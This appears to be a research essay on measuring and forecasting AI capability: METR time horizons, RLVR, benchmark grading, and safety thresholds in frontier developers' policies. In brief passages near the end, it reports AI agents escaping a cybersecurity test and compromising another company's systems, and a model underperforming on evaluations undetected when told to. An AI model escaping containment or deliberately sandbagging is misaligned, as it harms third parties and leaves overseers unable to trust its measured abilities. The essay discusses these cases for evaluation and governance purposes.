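These figures show that human difficulty is a useful but loose guide to difficulty for agents. That is consistent with METR's own suite, where a two-hour task is harder for AI than a one-hour task only about 62% of the time. The benchmark's results by length also support this, since completion falls towards zero on the longest workflows. The figures do undermine the stronger claim, which METR doesn't make, that a model can be trusted with anything a person finds easy.

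A lack of automatic grading can't explain the low scores. Programs determine about 88% of the total score by checking the final state of files and websites, and language models judge the rest. But building such tasks is slow. The team set up 31 websites of its own, and two people worked through every task to check that it was fair. RLVR needs training environments as well as graders, and a lab can produce coding environments much more cheaply than realistic office environments. Poor results on computer use could therefore reflect where labs have concentrated their training.

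*InteractiveWorld* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) measures task length in actions instead of hours. The model being tested sees a simulated room through the eyes of a person, played by a second AI model, and tells that person what to do. A program checks where every object ends up. Success rates fall as tasks require more actions. Claude Fable 5.1, the best of 12 models, helped the person choose correctly in 85% of decision tasks, such as comparing two suppliers' offers, but succeeded in only 20% of tasks that need step-by-step guidance and 25% of those that need planning.

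The simulated person completed every task when given perfect instructions and none without help, so it doesn't explain the assistants' failures. But difficulty depends on more than the number of actions. In one "prevention" task, the assistant only has to remember that a fridge and a window are open and mention them before the user leaves home. Fable 5.1 passed half of the tasks in this category, and no other model passed more than 35%. With 20 tasks in each category, small differences mean little, but failures this common on such short tasks show that length is only loosely related to difficulty.

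### The same code under two graders

The best way to separate grading from length is to grade the same work in two ways. METR did this in 2025 with 18 real tasks from two open-source software projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, but none of the passing code was ready to merge, because it had gaps in its tests or documentation or fell short of the project's standards. METR's later work on SWE-bench found a smaller gap. According to *AI time horizons double every seven months METR study shows* (2026), maintainers rejected half of the submissions that had passed the benchmark's tests, because of poor quality or breaches of convention.

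Human time is the same under both graders, so task length can't explain these gaps. RLVR plausibly contributes, since training on tests doesn't reward the qualities that tests miss. But a gap would appear even without RLVR, because maintainers accept only code that works and also meets the project's standards. Fewer submissions can meet both requirements than can pass the tests alone, whether a person or a model wrote them. Showing that RLVR makes the gap larger would require comparing models before and after RLVR, or comparing them with human programmers whose code passes the same tests.

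Strict graders can also change the shape of the success curve. If a model has a two-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, and reviewers reject half of its passing work at every task length, its success rate falls from 86% to 43% on 15-minute tasks and from 14% to 7% on 16-hour tasks. The slope between those lengths drops from 0.60 to 0.38, and the model no longer has a 50% horizon because its success rate stays below 50% even on the shortest tasks.

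Any cause of failure that is equally common on short and long tasks flattens the curve of success rate against human completion time. An agent that sometimes misreads the screen or lacks a password will fail at some easy tasks, so its curve will look flatter regardless of how it was trained.

Stricter grading isn't a good explanation for the office survey, though. Raising the standard from minimally acceptable to as good as an average worker's output lowered the success rate from 60% to 50% and left the slope almost unchanged, at 0.26 per tenfold increase in human time. Requiring better-than-average work lowered the success rate to 27% and the slope to 0.21.

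### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of the tasks its researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. These were real assignments, so they weren't selected for being gradable by a program.

Human time still seems to predict success on this work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares OpenAI's internal data with horizons extrapolated from benchmarks. His figures imply that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes. By a rough calculation, the fall from there to 46% at around three hours gives a slope of about 0.4, which is shallower than on METR's suite but several times steeper than on written office tasks. The true slope may be steeper, because researchers may delegate a long task only when they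 expect the agent to succeed.

The type of work also makes a large difference. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a trained model for its users. If both rates refer to tasks of two to four hours, the gap is as large as the effect of making a task 16 times longer at a slope of 0.6. If monitoring tasks are usually shorter, length accounts for some of the gap. The comparison is a candidate for a split only to the extent that the human times match.

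Even if the tasks were equally long, checkability would not easily explain this split. A program can test whether inference code gives the right output and how fast it runs. Deciding whether a training run looks healthy takes at least as much judgment. If agents did best wherever programs can grade the result, inference code should be one of their strengths. Familiarity with OpenAI's own systems may matter more, because new inference code has to fit a large private codebase.

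### Tasks that need judgment

In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues tried to measure judgment directly. Newsroom America reports that models produced evaluation designs that METR's researchers couldn't use, and that they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The philosophy result is easier to interpret because it compares models with people, whereas a demanding researcher might reject most people's evaluation designs too.

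Models' judgment is improving, however. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, whereas models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Neither task has a checkable counterpart of equal length, so neither can be used to establish that performance differs between checkable and uncheckable work.

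Models look stronger on research tasks with a measurable goal. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially more capable than Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because of its results on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR still thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

That contrast fits the split we would expect from RLVR, but it also fits the simpler explanation that speeding up one training run is a much smaller job than automating a whole field of research.

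### Missing context and poor perception

Much of the gap between benchmarks and real work may come from what people already know. Naam puts horizons extrapolated from benchmarks at 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's, both at 80% success. He attributes the gap to benchmarks that favour clear-cut tasks over messy real work.

But human time means different things in the two settings. METR times skilled newcomers, while an OpenAI researcher who calls something a three-hour task is probably thinking of a colleague who knows the code. If newcomers at OpenAI would take 5 to 18 times as long as insiders, as METR's contractors did compared with its own staff, the 33-fold gap would shrink to between two- and sevenfold. The rest could come from RLVR, stricter standards, or errors in the extrapolation.

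If this explanation is right, giving an agent better documentation, or letting it work in the same codebase for months, should close much of the gap without any change in its training. If the gap instead comes from RLVR's focus on checkable work, extra context should help much less.

Poor perception is a weaker explanation for agents' failures at computer use than it used to be. METR blamed it for the short computer-use horizons of 2025, but *OSWORLD 2.0* finds that agents handle individual clicks and code well on the newer tasks. They fail because they lose track of stated constraints, miss messages that arrive while they work, and guess when they should ask the user. They also spend less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes. These are problems with managing long tasks, and they should get worse with length. In the physical world, however, *InteractiveWorld* identifies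 perception as a main bottleneck, alongside memory and communication.

### Has the gap grown with RLVR?

If RLVR causes the gap between checkable work and other work, models should have improved faster on checkable work since late 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that this speedup may not extend to work that is harder to verify. It found no speedup on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine learning problems that models solve without external tools, but had too little earlier data to reliably detect one. Epoch AI suggests a possible reason is that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that format.

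Comparing log-odds of success avoids the distortion that flat success curves cause in time horizons. On the office tasks, leading models' log-odds rose by about 0.41 a year at any given task length. On METR's suite, a horizon that doubles every four to seven months implies a rise of 1.0 to 1.8 a year, if log-odds fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length. OpenAI's agents went from 23% to 46% success on two-to-four-hour research tasks in seven months, a rise in log-odds of about 1.8 a year.

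Progress has been at least twice as fast on METR's tasks as on written office work, as expected from RLVR. The OpenAI figures suggest that the gains extend to real research work, much of which involves code, although agents are still less reliable there than on benchmarks. But the office data end in August 2025, while OpenAI's run from March to October 2026. Unreliable ratings would also make the measured gains smaller than the true ones. If workers misjudged a fifth of the answers, the true gain on office tasks would be about 0.8 a year, not far below the bottom of METR's range.

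## What forecasts of AI progress should use

Forecasters usually predict when AI could do a month of someone's work by extending the trend in time horizons. That trend summarizes progress on checkable software tasks well. For broader forecasts, it is safer to use success rates at fixed human completion times, recorded separately for checkable work and for work that calls for judgment. Some capability scores don't use human time, but they can't place tasks that no model has solved yet on a difficulty scale.

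### From horizons to dates

A forecaster takes the horizons of the leading models and fits a straight line to their logarithms:

log₂(h) = c + r·T

where h is the horizon, T is the release date in years and r is the number of doublings a year. Extending the line gives a date for any horizon. METR found that this exponential trend fitted models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a linear or a hyperbolic one. It also rejects an S-shaped trend, because growth has not begun to slow, and small changes in the data would move the estimated ceiling enormously.

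Growth has sped up. The first three doubling times in the table come from ryan_greenblatt, and the last comes from METR's November 2026 update, as reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The final column assumes a slope of 0.6.

| Period | Doubling time | Doublings a year | Yearly rise in log-odds at a fixed task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend, as of August 2025 | 210 days | 1.7 | 1.0 |
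| 2024 | 185 days | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 2025, to August | 135 days | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months (about 110 days) | 3.3 | 2.0 |

Faisal adds that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If the current trend continues from 40 hours, models will reach 50% success on work-month tasks (167 hours) in about 7 months and on work-year tasks (2,000 hours) in about 20 months. At a slope of 0.6, they will reach 80% success on tasks of any given length about 8 months after they reach 50%.

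A trend line can be fitted to any set of horizons, but extending it beyond the measured tasks assumes that human time tracks difficulty, so that going from 40 hours to 80 takes a model as much improvement as going from 20 to 40. If models' log-odds of success on tasks of a fixed length rise by v a year, and fall by b each time task length doubles, then the horizon doubles r = v/b times a year. With v at 2.0, it doubles every 3.6 months if b is 0.6, but every 1.8 months if b is 0.3. Models have probably already passed through one range of task lengths where b is low, between 2 and 30 minutes.

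Cotra gives a reason, unrelated to RLVR, to expect time horizons to rise sharply once they reach very long tasks. People can divide a month-long project into parts and work on them at the same time, which they can't usefully do when debugging one failing test. Many projects that take months may therefore consist of tasks that take a few weeks each. If so, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks could handle projects of almost any size, with some agents managing others.

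Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because splitting a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months. One of Cotra's colleagues at METR has proposed measuring long tasks by the calendar time a large team would need. That might track difficulty better, but timing whole teams would cost even more than timing individuals.

### A forecast checked within weeks

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% horizon that any model would have by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest at the time, about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, and at that rate the longest would reach somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours in case the recent, faster growth was real. The 20th percentile was about 15 hours and the 80th about 40.

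In February, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra's median forecast from January implied just under 7 hours for a model released when Opus 4.6 was. That is within the measurement's very wide confidence interval, so this result alone could not refute the forecast. But Cotra also had evidence from AI agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler, and had converted a large game to run on a different system, all of which would take people weeks or months. In March, Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that horizons on METR's kind of task would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026.

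If a work week means 40 hours, the November result is at the 80th percentile of the January forecast and well below the March guess. The January range was reasonably accurate, although its median was too low. The comparison is rough, because METR had added much longer tasks in the meantime and some newer models may have longer horizons than GPT-6 Astra.

### Is RLVR's boost temporary?

Time horizons began to grow faster in 2024, at about the time developers adopted RLVR. One explanation is that RLVR's share of computing power was growing from almost nothing, which can happen only once.

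If RLVR takes 1% of the compute used to train a model, increasing it tenfold adds only 9% to total training compute. A second tenfold increase adds 83%, and a third multiplies the total by 5.5. Once RLVR is a large part of training, it can grow only about as fast as the developer's whole budget. Horizons might then go back to doubling every seven months, and growing from a work week to a work month would take 14 months instead of 7.

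The timing fits, and Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics. The faster growth doesn't seem to come from flatter curves, since the slopes of OpenAI's models were about the same before and after RLVR became widespread. However, the gains from RLVR have been gradual. Greenblatt thought greatly scaled-up reinforcement learning might produce an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours. No slowdown had appeared by November 2026, but that doesn't refute the argument, because RLVR's share of compute may still be rising and developers rarely publish it.

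A rival explanation for the recent pace is that AI is speeding up AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) describes a METR investigation of Anthropic that found capabilities progressed about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz 2026) gives the interval as 1.3 to 3 times. The investigators think automation is now the main cause of the faster pace, but the public version of the report omits their reasons.

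If they are right, the faster pace could continue or increase even after RLVR's share of compute levels off. Cotra points out that AI would have to contribute more and more just to keep the pace constant, because improvements get harder to find. METR's public trend shows a smaller change, with horizons growing only about a quarter faster than in 2025. But a trend line that includes older models would only partly show a recent acceleration.

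*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that the speedup of 2024 may also be partly an artefact of measurement. About a quarter of METR's tasks are single-step items that take people seconds, and progress appears to accelerate just as models finish those and move on to longer tasks. Longer tasks contain many steps, so the same improvement in reliability raises their scores more, and steady progress would look like an acceleration. For example, if success on each step rises from 90% to 95%, success on a ten-step task rises from 35% to 60%.

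The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a separate measure that combines scores from many benchmarks, also shows a speedup in 2024. But many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and reasoning appeared from that year on. Lewis found that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. The two measures might therefore be distorted in the same way.

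Lewis calls this case far from conclusive. It also can't easily explain why growth kept accelerating after 2024, since leading models had mastered the single-step items by early 2025.

Confirming the RLVR explanation would require developers to publish how much compute they used for each model's RLVR. If it is right, growth in time horizons should slow as RLVR's share of training compute levels off, even if total compute keeps growing at the same rate. The speedup should also be greater on checkable tasks than on judgment tasks of the same length.

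A lab could estimate the size of the effect directly by training copies of one model with different amounts of RLVR and measuring how much each tenfold increase lengthens the horizon. Growth in RLVR would have to add about 1.6 doublings a year to explain the whole change from 1.7 to 3.3.

### Ability scores without hours

Forecasters who no longer trust human completion time could instead track Rasch ability, which is estimated only from which tasks AIs pass and fail. When an AI's ability rises by 1, its odds of success on every task are multiplied by about 2.7.

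On METR's suite, the resulting trend would look much like the trend in time horizons. In the Rasch model, if every AI attempts every task, the number of successes determines an AI's estimated ability. Lewis shows that the logarithm of the time horizon is also nearly linear in the total score, with each doubling of the horizon adding about six percentage points. At the current doubling time, the score rises 20 points a year, which is why models run out of tasks so quickly.

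If RLVR made some long tasks easy for all the AIs, Rasch ability would still be a valid summary of METR's results. But a forecaster also needs to know where future tasks fall on the difficulty scale. If every AI has failed a task, the results show only that it is harder than anything they can do. People can still estimate how long the task would take a human. This is the best reason to keep human time in forecasts, even though it is an imperfect guide to difficulty.

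The ECI covers much more than METR's suite. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, developed the method because most benchmarks are useful only for a short time before models get nearly everything right. Their method joins many benchmarks into one long scale, using the equation

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates models. The function σ turns log-odds into a proportion. This is the two-parameter model from item response theory, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks.

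The fitting procedure finds the capabilities, difficulties and values of α that together best match the published scores. It applies a mild penalty (ridge regression) that pulls the values of α towards zero, and it adjusts for guessing and faulty questions. The units are arbitrary. GPT-5's capability was 2.7 when the index began and is 150 now because Epoch AI changed the scale.

The ECI doesn't use human completion time, so it isn't affected if human time stops tracking difficulty for AI. But RLVR can still distort it through the mix of benchmarks. The index treats each benchmark as a single question and draws on roughly 50 benchmarks and 200 models, with most models tested on only a minority of the benchmarks. If researchers add many hard coding benchmarks, models that are especially good at coding will appear to gain general capability. If most of the benchmarks are checkable tasks, the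 index could rise quickly while models improve little at anything else.

Some forecasters convert the ECI back into hours, which reintroduces human completion time. For the strongest models of 1 September 2026, one such conversion gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon in OpenAI's data on its own research. The ratio falls to 33 when he compares the same models, but he also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

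METR has its own combined capability index, the MCI, and Kinniment and colleagues describe its modelling method in an appendix to the November update. If the MCI is fitted using human completion times, errors in the estimated times of long tasks can affect it as they affect time horizons. Otherwise, forecasters need another way to relate an MCI value to real work.

### Success rates at fixed human times

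Another option is to keep human time but drop the assumption that a single curve describes success at every length. A forecaster can group tasks into bands, such as one hour, four hours and sixteen hours, and follow each band separately:

logit p = c + v·T

where p is the success rate of leading models in that band, T is the release date and v is the yearly rise in log-odds. Logistic regression gives a separate c and v for each band. If models now succeed on 30% of sixteen-hour tasks and v is 2, they should succeed on 76% a year later.

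This method can also show whether human time is becoming a worse measure of difficulty for AI. If v is the same in every band, the slope of the success curve isn't changing. If v is higher for longer tasks, the curve is flattening. If success on sixteen-hour tasks overtakes success on four-hour tasks, the relationship between human time and difficulty has reversed between those two lengths.

Bands need far more tasks than a single curve does. Detecting a 20-point reversal takes about 100 tasks in each band, so METR's 228 tasks are too few for several bands. Bands also have to be replaced. At a v of 2, success rises from 10% to 90% in a little over two years, after which the band shows almost no further progress. The forecaster then needs longer tasks and people to time them.

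### Two models with the same horizon

Splitting tasks into bands doesn't help if every band contains only tasks that a program can grade. Progress may be slower on work that programs can't grade, such as choosing a research direction, and a single time horizon computed over both kinds of work can hide the difference.

Suppose a suite has equal numbers of checkable and judgment tasks at every length, and each kind has its own success curve with a slope of 0.6. Model A has an eight-hour horizon on both kinds. Model B has a 64-hour horizon on checkable tasks and a one-hour horizon on judgment tasks. On eight-hour tasks, B passes 86% of the checkable tasks and 14% of the judgment tasks, for an average of 50%. Both models therefore have a pooled horizon of eight hours.

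Now suppose the successors of both models improve at the same rates, with horizons doubling every 4 months on checkable tasks and every 12 months on judgment tasks. The table compares a forecast from the pooled trend with separate forecasts for each kind of task.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled horizon now | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| Pooled horizon in a year | 32 hours | 32 hours |
| Time until a pooled horizon of 40 hours | 1.2 years | 1.2 years |
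| Time until a 40-hour horizon on checkable tasks | 9 months | already reached |
| Time until a 40-hour horizon on judgment tasks | 2.3 years | 5.3 years |

The pooled trend gives the same date for both models, and that date is wrong for both kinds of work. For B's successors on judgment tasks, it is about four years too early. More measurements of the pooled horizon would not reveal the error, because the horizon keeps doubling every six months for both models. The 80% horizon gives some indication of it, since it is 97 minutes for A but only 35 minutes for B, whose pooled curve is much shallower.

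The 12-month doubling time is an assumption. People have to grade judgment tasks, so measuring their trend is slow and expensive. Separate horizons make sense only if success falls clearly with task length within each kind of task. For written office work, where success barely changed with length, forecasters should use success rates instead.

A more flexible method adds other features of a task to human time:

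logit p = aⱼ − b·log₂(t) − c₁J − c₂K − c₃F

Here J is 1 for tasks that need human judgment to grade and 0 for checkable ones, K rates how much background knowledge of the project a task requires, and F is how long it takes to find out whether an attempt worked. The forecaster can fit all the models and tasks together with logistic regression, then test the result on families of tasks left out of the fit.

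Dividing c₁ by b expresses the added difficulty of needing judgment as a number of doublings in human completion time. If b is 0.6 and c₁ is 1.8, the result is three doublings, so a two-hour task that needs judgment is as hard for AI as a sixteen-hour checkable one. Estimating c₁ separately for older and newer models would show whether the gap between the two kinds of task is growing.

The main difficulty is that these features tend to occur together. Long projects usually need more context and give slower feedback, so forecasters can't use a regression to identify which feature causes the failures unless the suite includes unusual combinations, such as short tasks with slow feedback. No existing suite seems to have enough of them. The table summarises the advantages and disadvantages of each measure for forecasting.

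| Measure | What goes in | What comes out | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Human times, passes and failures | Hours | Differences between tasks of equal length |
| Rasch ability | Passes and failures on shared tasks | Ability in log-odds | The position of tasks no model has solved |
| ECI | Overall scores on many benchmarks | An index with arbitrary units | Hours, and differences within each benchmark |
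| Success at fixed human times | Many timed tasks in each band | A success rate for each band | A single headline number |
| Separate horizons | Timed tasks of both kinds, with human graders | Two horizons | Precision, since each uses only some of the tasks |
| Human time plus other predictors | Human times and ratings of each task | Predicted success on a described task | Simplicity, and certainty about which feature matters |

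### Whether equal steps are really equal

Lewis argues that whether AI progress looks exponential depends on the scale used to measure it. To say that capability is growing exponentially, a forecaster needs a scale on which each unit is the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. In Lewis's view, no capability scale has this property, so the objection applies to all of the measures above.

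The 50% horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. In minutes, that gain is larger than all earlier progress combined. It is also 1.3 doublings, or roughly eight percentage points on METR's suite, which seems like a good but unremarkable update.

The ECI's units depend on the choice of σ, the curve fitted to benchmark scores. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fits the scores about as well as the logistic curve, but it spaces the models differently. Rasch ability has equal intervals in the log-odds of passing test items, but equal gains in log-odds are not necessarily equal gains in capability.

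Lewis also suggests that the exponential growth in time horizons could come from how human completion times rise with difficulty. Psychologists find that these times vary multiplicatively, so a somewhat harder problem takes a person several times as long. If models improve by equal steps in difficulty, the human completion times of the tasks they can do will grow exponentially.

The best argument for using human time is that it has a meaning outside the test. Employers pay for hours of work, so a task that takes a person 40 hours costs a week's wages, whatever theory of capability one holds. Twenty points on the ECI have no such interpretation. Lewis accepts that horizons make more sense as a measure of economic usefulness than of intelligence, but thinks this helps only a little. As horizons rose from about one hour to five, METR's studies of programmers found that AI's effect on their speed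 ranged from a 20% loss to a 20% gain, though these results come with many caveats.

The reply also holds only where models succeed less often on tasks that take humans longer. If models do almost as badly on 15-minute tasks as on much longer ones, a 100-hour horizon isn't informative, even though an hour of office work has a clear price.

Forecasters can avoid much of this dispute by predicting events, such as the date when a model first passes half of a fixed set of 40-hour tasks. That date is the same on every scale. They still have to choose a scale for the trend, but they can judge it by how well its forecasts match later results. The leading model's time horizon went from 39 minutes with o1 in December 2024 to 293 minutes with Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Adding the same number of minutes again (a linear scale) predicts a horizon of about 9 hours in November 2026, while continuing at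 the same rate of doubling (a logarithmic scale) predicts about 39 hours. METR's update put recent models at about a work week. The logarithmic scale did far better here, although two starting points picked with hindsight make a weak test.

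## What safety thresholds should use

A safety threshold is a level of capability at which a developer or regulator must act, for example by adding safeguards, delaying a release or halting training. It is better to base thresholds on tests of the dangerous tasks themselves, with a margin for measurement error. Human completion time is a poor basis because a model may easily complete a particular dangerous task that takes people weeks. A time horizon is still useful as an early warning that those tests are due.

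### Where human time appears

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 developers that have published such policies. The clearest use of human time was in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which Anthropic has since replaced. The policy had two thresholds for automated AI research, the lower of which was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. To rule out both, Anthropic only had to show that a model could not yet do "a wide range of 2-8 hour software engineering tasks". If a model could do them, Anthropic would prepare rather than halt. It would aim to have stronger security nearly in place, publish an update and start testing for the thresholds themselves.

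A safety threshold can use failure on short tasks to rule out success on longer ones only if success falls as human time rises. A researcher's job includes many half-day programming tasks, so a model that can't do those presumably can't do the job. But if RLVR has improved performance much more on some kinds of task than on others, a model could fail many ordinary two-hour tasks and still excel at the week-long optimisation problems that speed up AI research.

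The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contains no task lengths. A model crosses the new threshold if it could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at up to five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress reaches "double the rate of progress" expected without much help from AI, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. If more computing power and better algorithms would normally multiply a model's effective scale by 9 in a year, doubling the rate means multiplying it by about 81.

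OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before release for models with High capability, and during development too for models with Critical capability. For AI self-improvement, High means an effect like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". Critical means either a superhuman research agent or producing a new generation of model in "1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", sustained for several months. The second Critical criterion uses calendar time for a whole company's research, not the time a person needs for a task.

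The OpenAI category closest to task length is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out, without human direction, a "long-horizon sequence of actions" that amounts to something like a cyberattack. OpenAI doesn't specify how many hours such a task would take. The wording may soon change, since Constantin (2026) reported in August that a new framework was on the way, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

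Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. For each main path to severe harm, it defines the threshold as "the minimal set of capabilities a model must possess" to cause that harm. The definition doesn't use task length. In April 2026, Google DeepMind (2025) added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes them but objects that the company still relies on its own judgment, with little outside accountability.

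In the EU, developers that follow the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) set their own thresholds for general-purpose AI. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, they must define measurable tiers of risk in advance, based on model capabilities, and each company decides how much risk to accept. A tier stated in hours of human work could meet those conditions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* instead groups its tiers by type of harm, such as cyber offence and loss of control.

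The EU's AI Act also has a threshold based on computing power. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. This threshold determines which companies the strictest rules cover, not when a company must stop. The code's drafters warn in *AI Act Documents* that the threshold may have suited a time when only a handful of models exceeded it.

The most recent proposal comes from a company, OpenAI, rather than from a bill. In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, notes that OpenAI suggests perplexity as the measure. Downes thinks the proposal amounts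 to no limits at all.

Perplexity normally measures how well a model predicts text. RLVR can greatly raise a model's success on tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a threshold based on perplexity alone could miss much of the capability that RLVR adds.

### One dangerous task is enough

Forecasts can be accurate despite large errors on individual tasks. If each human time is off by about 1.5 doublings and the errors are independent, the average over 100 tasks is off by only about 0.15 doublings. Safety thresholds don't benefit from this averaging, because a single dangerous task that is easier for AI than its human time suggests can be enough to cause a disaster.

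The spread in difficulty that Moss found among METR's tasks implies that about 2% of tasks are at least as easy for AI as a typical task 22 times shorter. Suppose a regulator lists 20 dangerous tasks that each take experts 44 hours, and a model has a two-hour horizon. There is a 37% chance that at least one of the 20 is no harder for the model than a typical two-hour task, which it would complete about half the time.

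This calculation assumes that the tasks are unrelated. RLVR could make matters worse by making a class of checkable tasks easier at once. Many cyberattacks are checkable, because a program can easily test whether an attack has gained control of a computer.

### Both errors on the same model

The hypothetical model from earlier has a 64-hour horizon on checkable tasks and a one-hour horizon on judgment tasks, with a slope of 0.6 for both. If a regulator requires action when a model's pooled horizon reaches 16 hours, whether this model reaches that threshold depends on which tasks are in the test suite.

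| Share of checkable tasks in the suite | Pooled horizon | Must the developer act? |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 hours | No |
| 80% | 37 hours | Yes |
| 100% | 64 hours | Yes |

This model completes 77% of checkable 16-hour tasks and 8% of those that need judgment. A regulator worried about cyberattacks would miss the danger if it used the first suite. If the concern is a model that can run a research programme alone, using the second suite would trigger action on a model that would probably choose its research questions badly. Adding more tasks in the same proportions would fix neither error, and a developer allowed to choose its own suite could pick one that gave the result it wanted.

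Measuring a separate horizon for each domain avoids this problem. If a harm requires only one skill, the threshold should use the longest horizon among the dangerous domains, so that weak office work can't offset strong hacking. If a harm requires several skills at once, as automating research does, the horizon for the weakest necessary skill is a better guide.

The highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. If five domains have the same true horizon and each estimate has an error of one doubling, the highest will overstate it by a factor of about 2.2 on average. This errs on the side of caution. A more serious problem is that some domains have no usable horizon. For example, AISI found that models succeeded too often on its cybersecurity tasks to calculate one.

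### Testing the dangerous tasks

A more direct method is to name the tasks that would make a model dangerous and test whether it can do them. OpenAI did this for its Astra model in 2026. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, and by 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the threshold.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes evidence of the model's hacking ability that didn't require estimating how long any of the tasks take a person. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than its predecessor while using far fewer tokens, and it found two previously unknown flaws during the test. In expert-led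 assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

A high score is strong evidence of danger, but a score of zero is weaker evidence of safety. If a model's true success rate is p and the tasks are independent, it fails all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

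p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all 20 tasks, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is 13.9%. A model that succeeds on one in ten such tasks would fail all 20 of them 12% of the time. Lowering the limit to 5% takes 59 tasks without a success, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. A single success in 20 raises the limit to about 22%.

A success rate of 14% could mean that the model has a 14% chance on every task. An attacker who tried ten times would then have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. Or the model might always succeed on 14% of tasks and never on the rest, which is closer to what METR's repeated runs show. Retrying wouldn't help in that case, but an attacker could choose targets the model can handle. Running 20 tasks six times each also provides less evidence than running 120 different tasks.

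Related tasks weaken the evidence further. If the 20 tasks came from five families, and a model always passed or failed all the tasks in a family together, the limit would be 45% instead of 14%. All 20 tasks in OpenAI's new test involve the same piece of software, so a score of zero would have been weak evidence about other targets.

A measured score also reflects a model's ability only if the model tries to do well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, when told to underperform, could do so without detection. If a model deliberately underperforms without being told to, OpenAI's framework allows evaluators to use a conservative upper bound in place of the measured score.

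### Expert judgment

A list of test tasks can leave out an important one. In 2024, Anthropic stopped using tests fixed in advance, partly because they might miss emerging risks. Expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get a model to do something dangerous, can uncover abilities that nobody thought to list.

But experts disagree about what meets OpenAI's Critical threshold. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and compromised another company's systems. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who thought OpenAI had to explain itself if this wasn't Critical. Another expert thought the threshold might require a more severe flaw, such as one that gives control of an operating system's core. A model can meet the threshold either by developing exploits for "many hardened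 real-world critical systems" (OpenAI doesn't define "many") or by devising and carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets.

The same problem affects thresholds for AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its lower threshold, but admitted that this conclusion required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's risk of sabotage as an extra precaution. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that outside bodies should decide whether a model has crossed the line. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI used outside evaluators for biology, cybersecurity and deliberate underperformance, but not for self-improvement.

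### Measured speed-up

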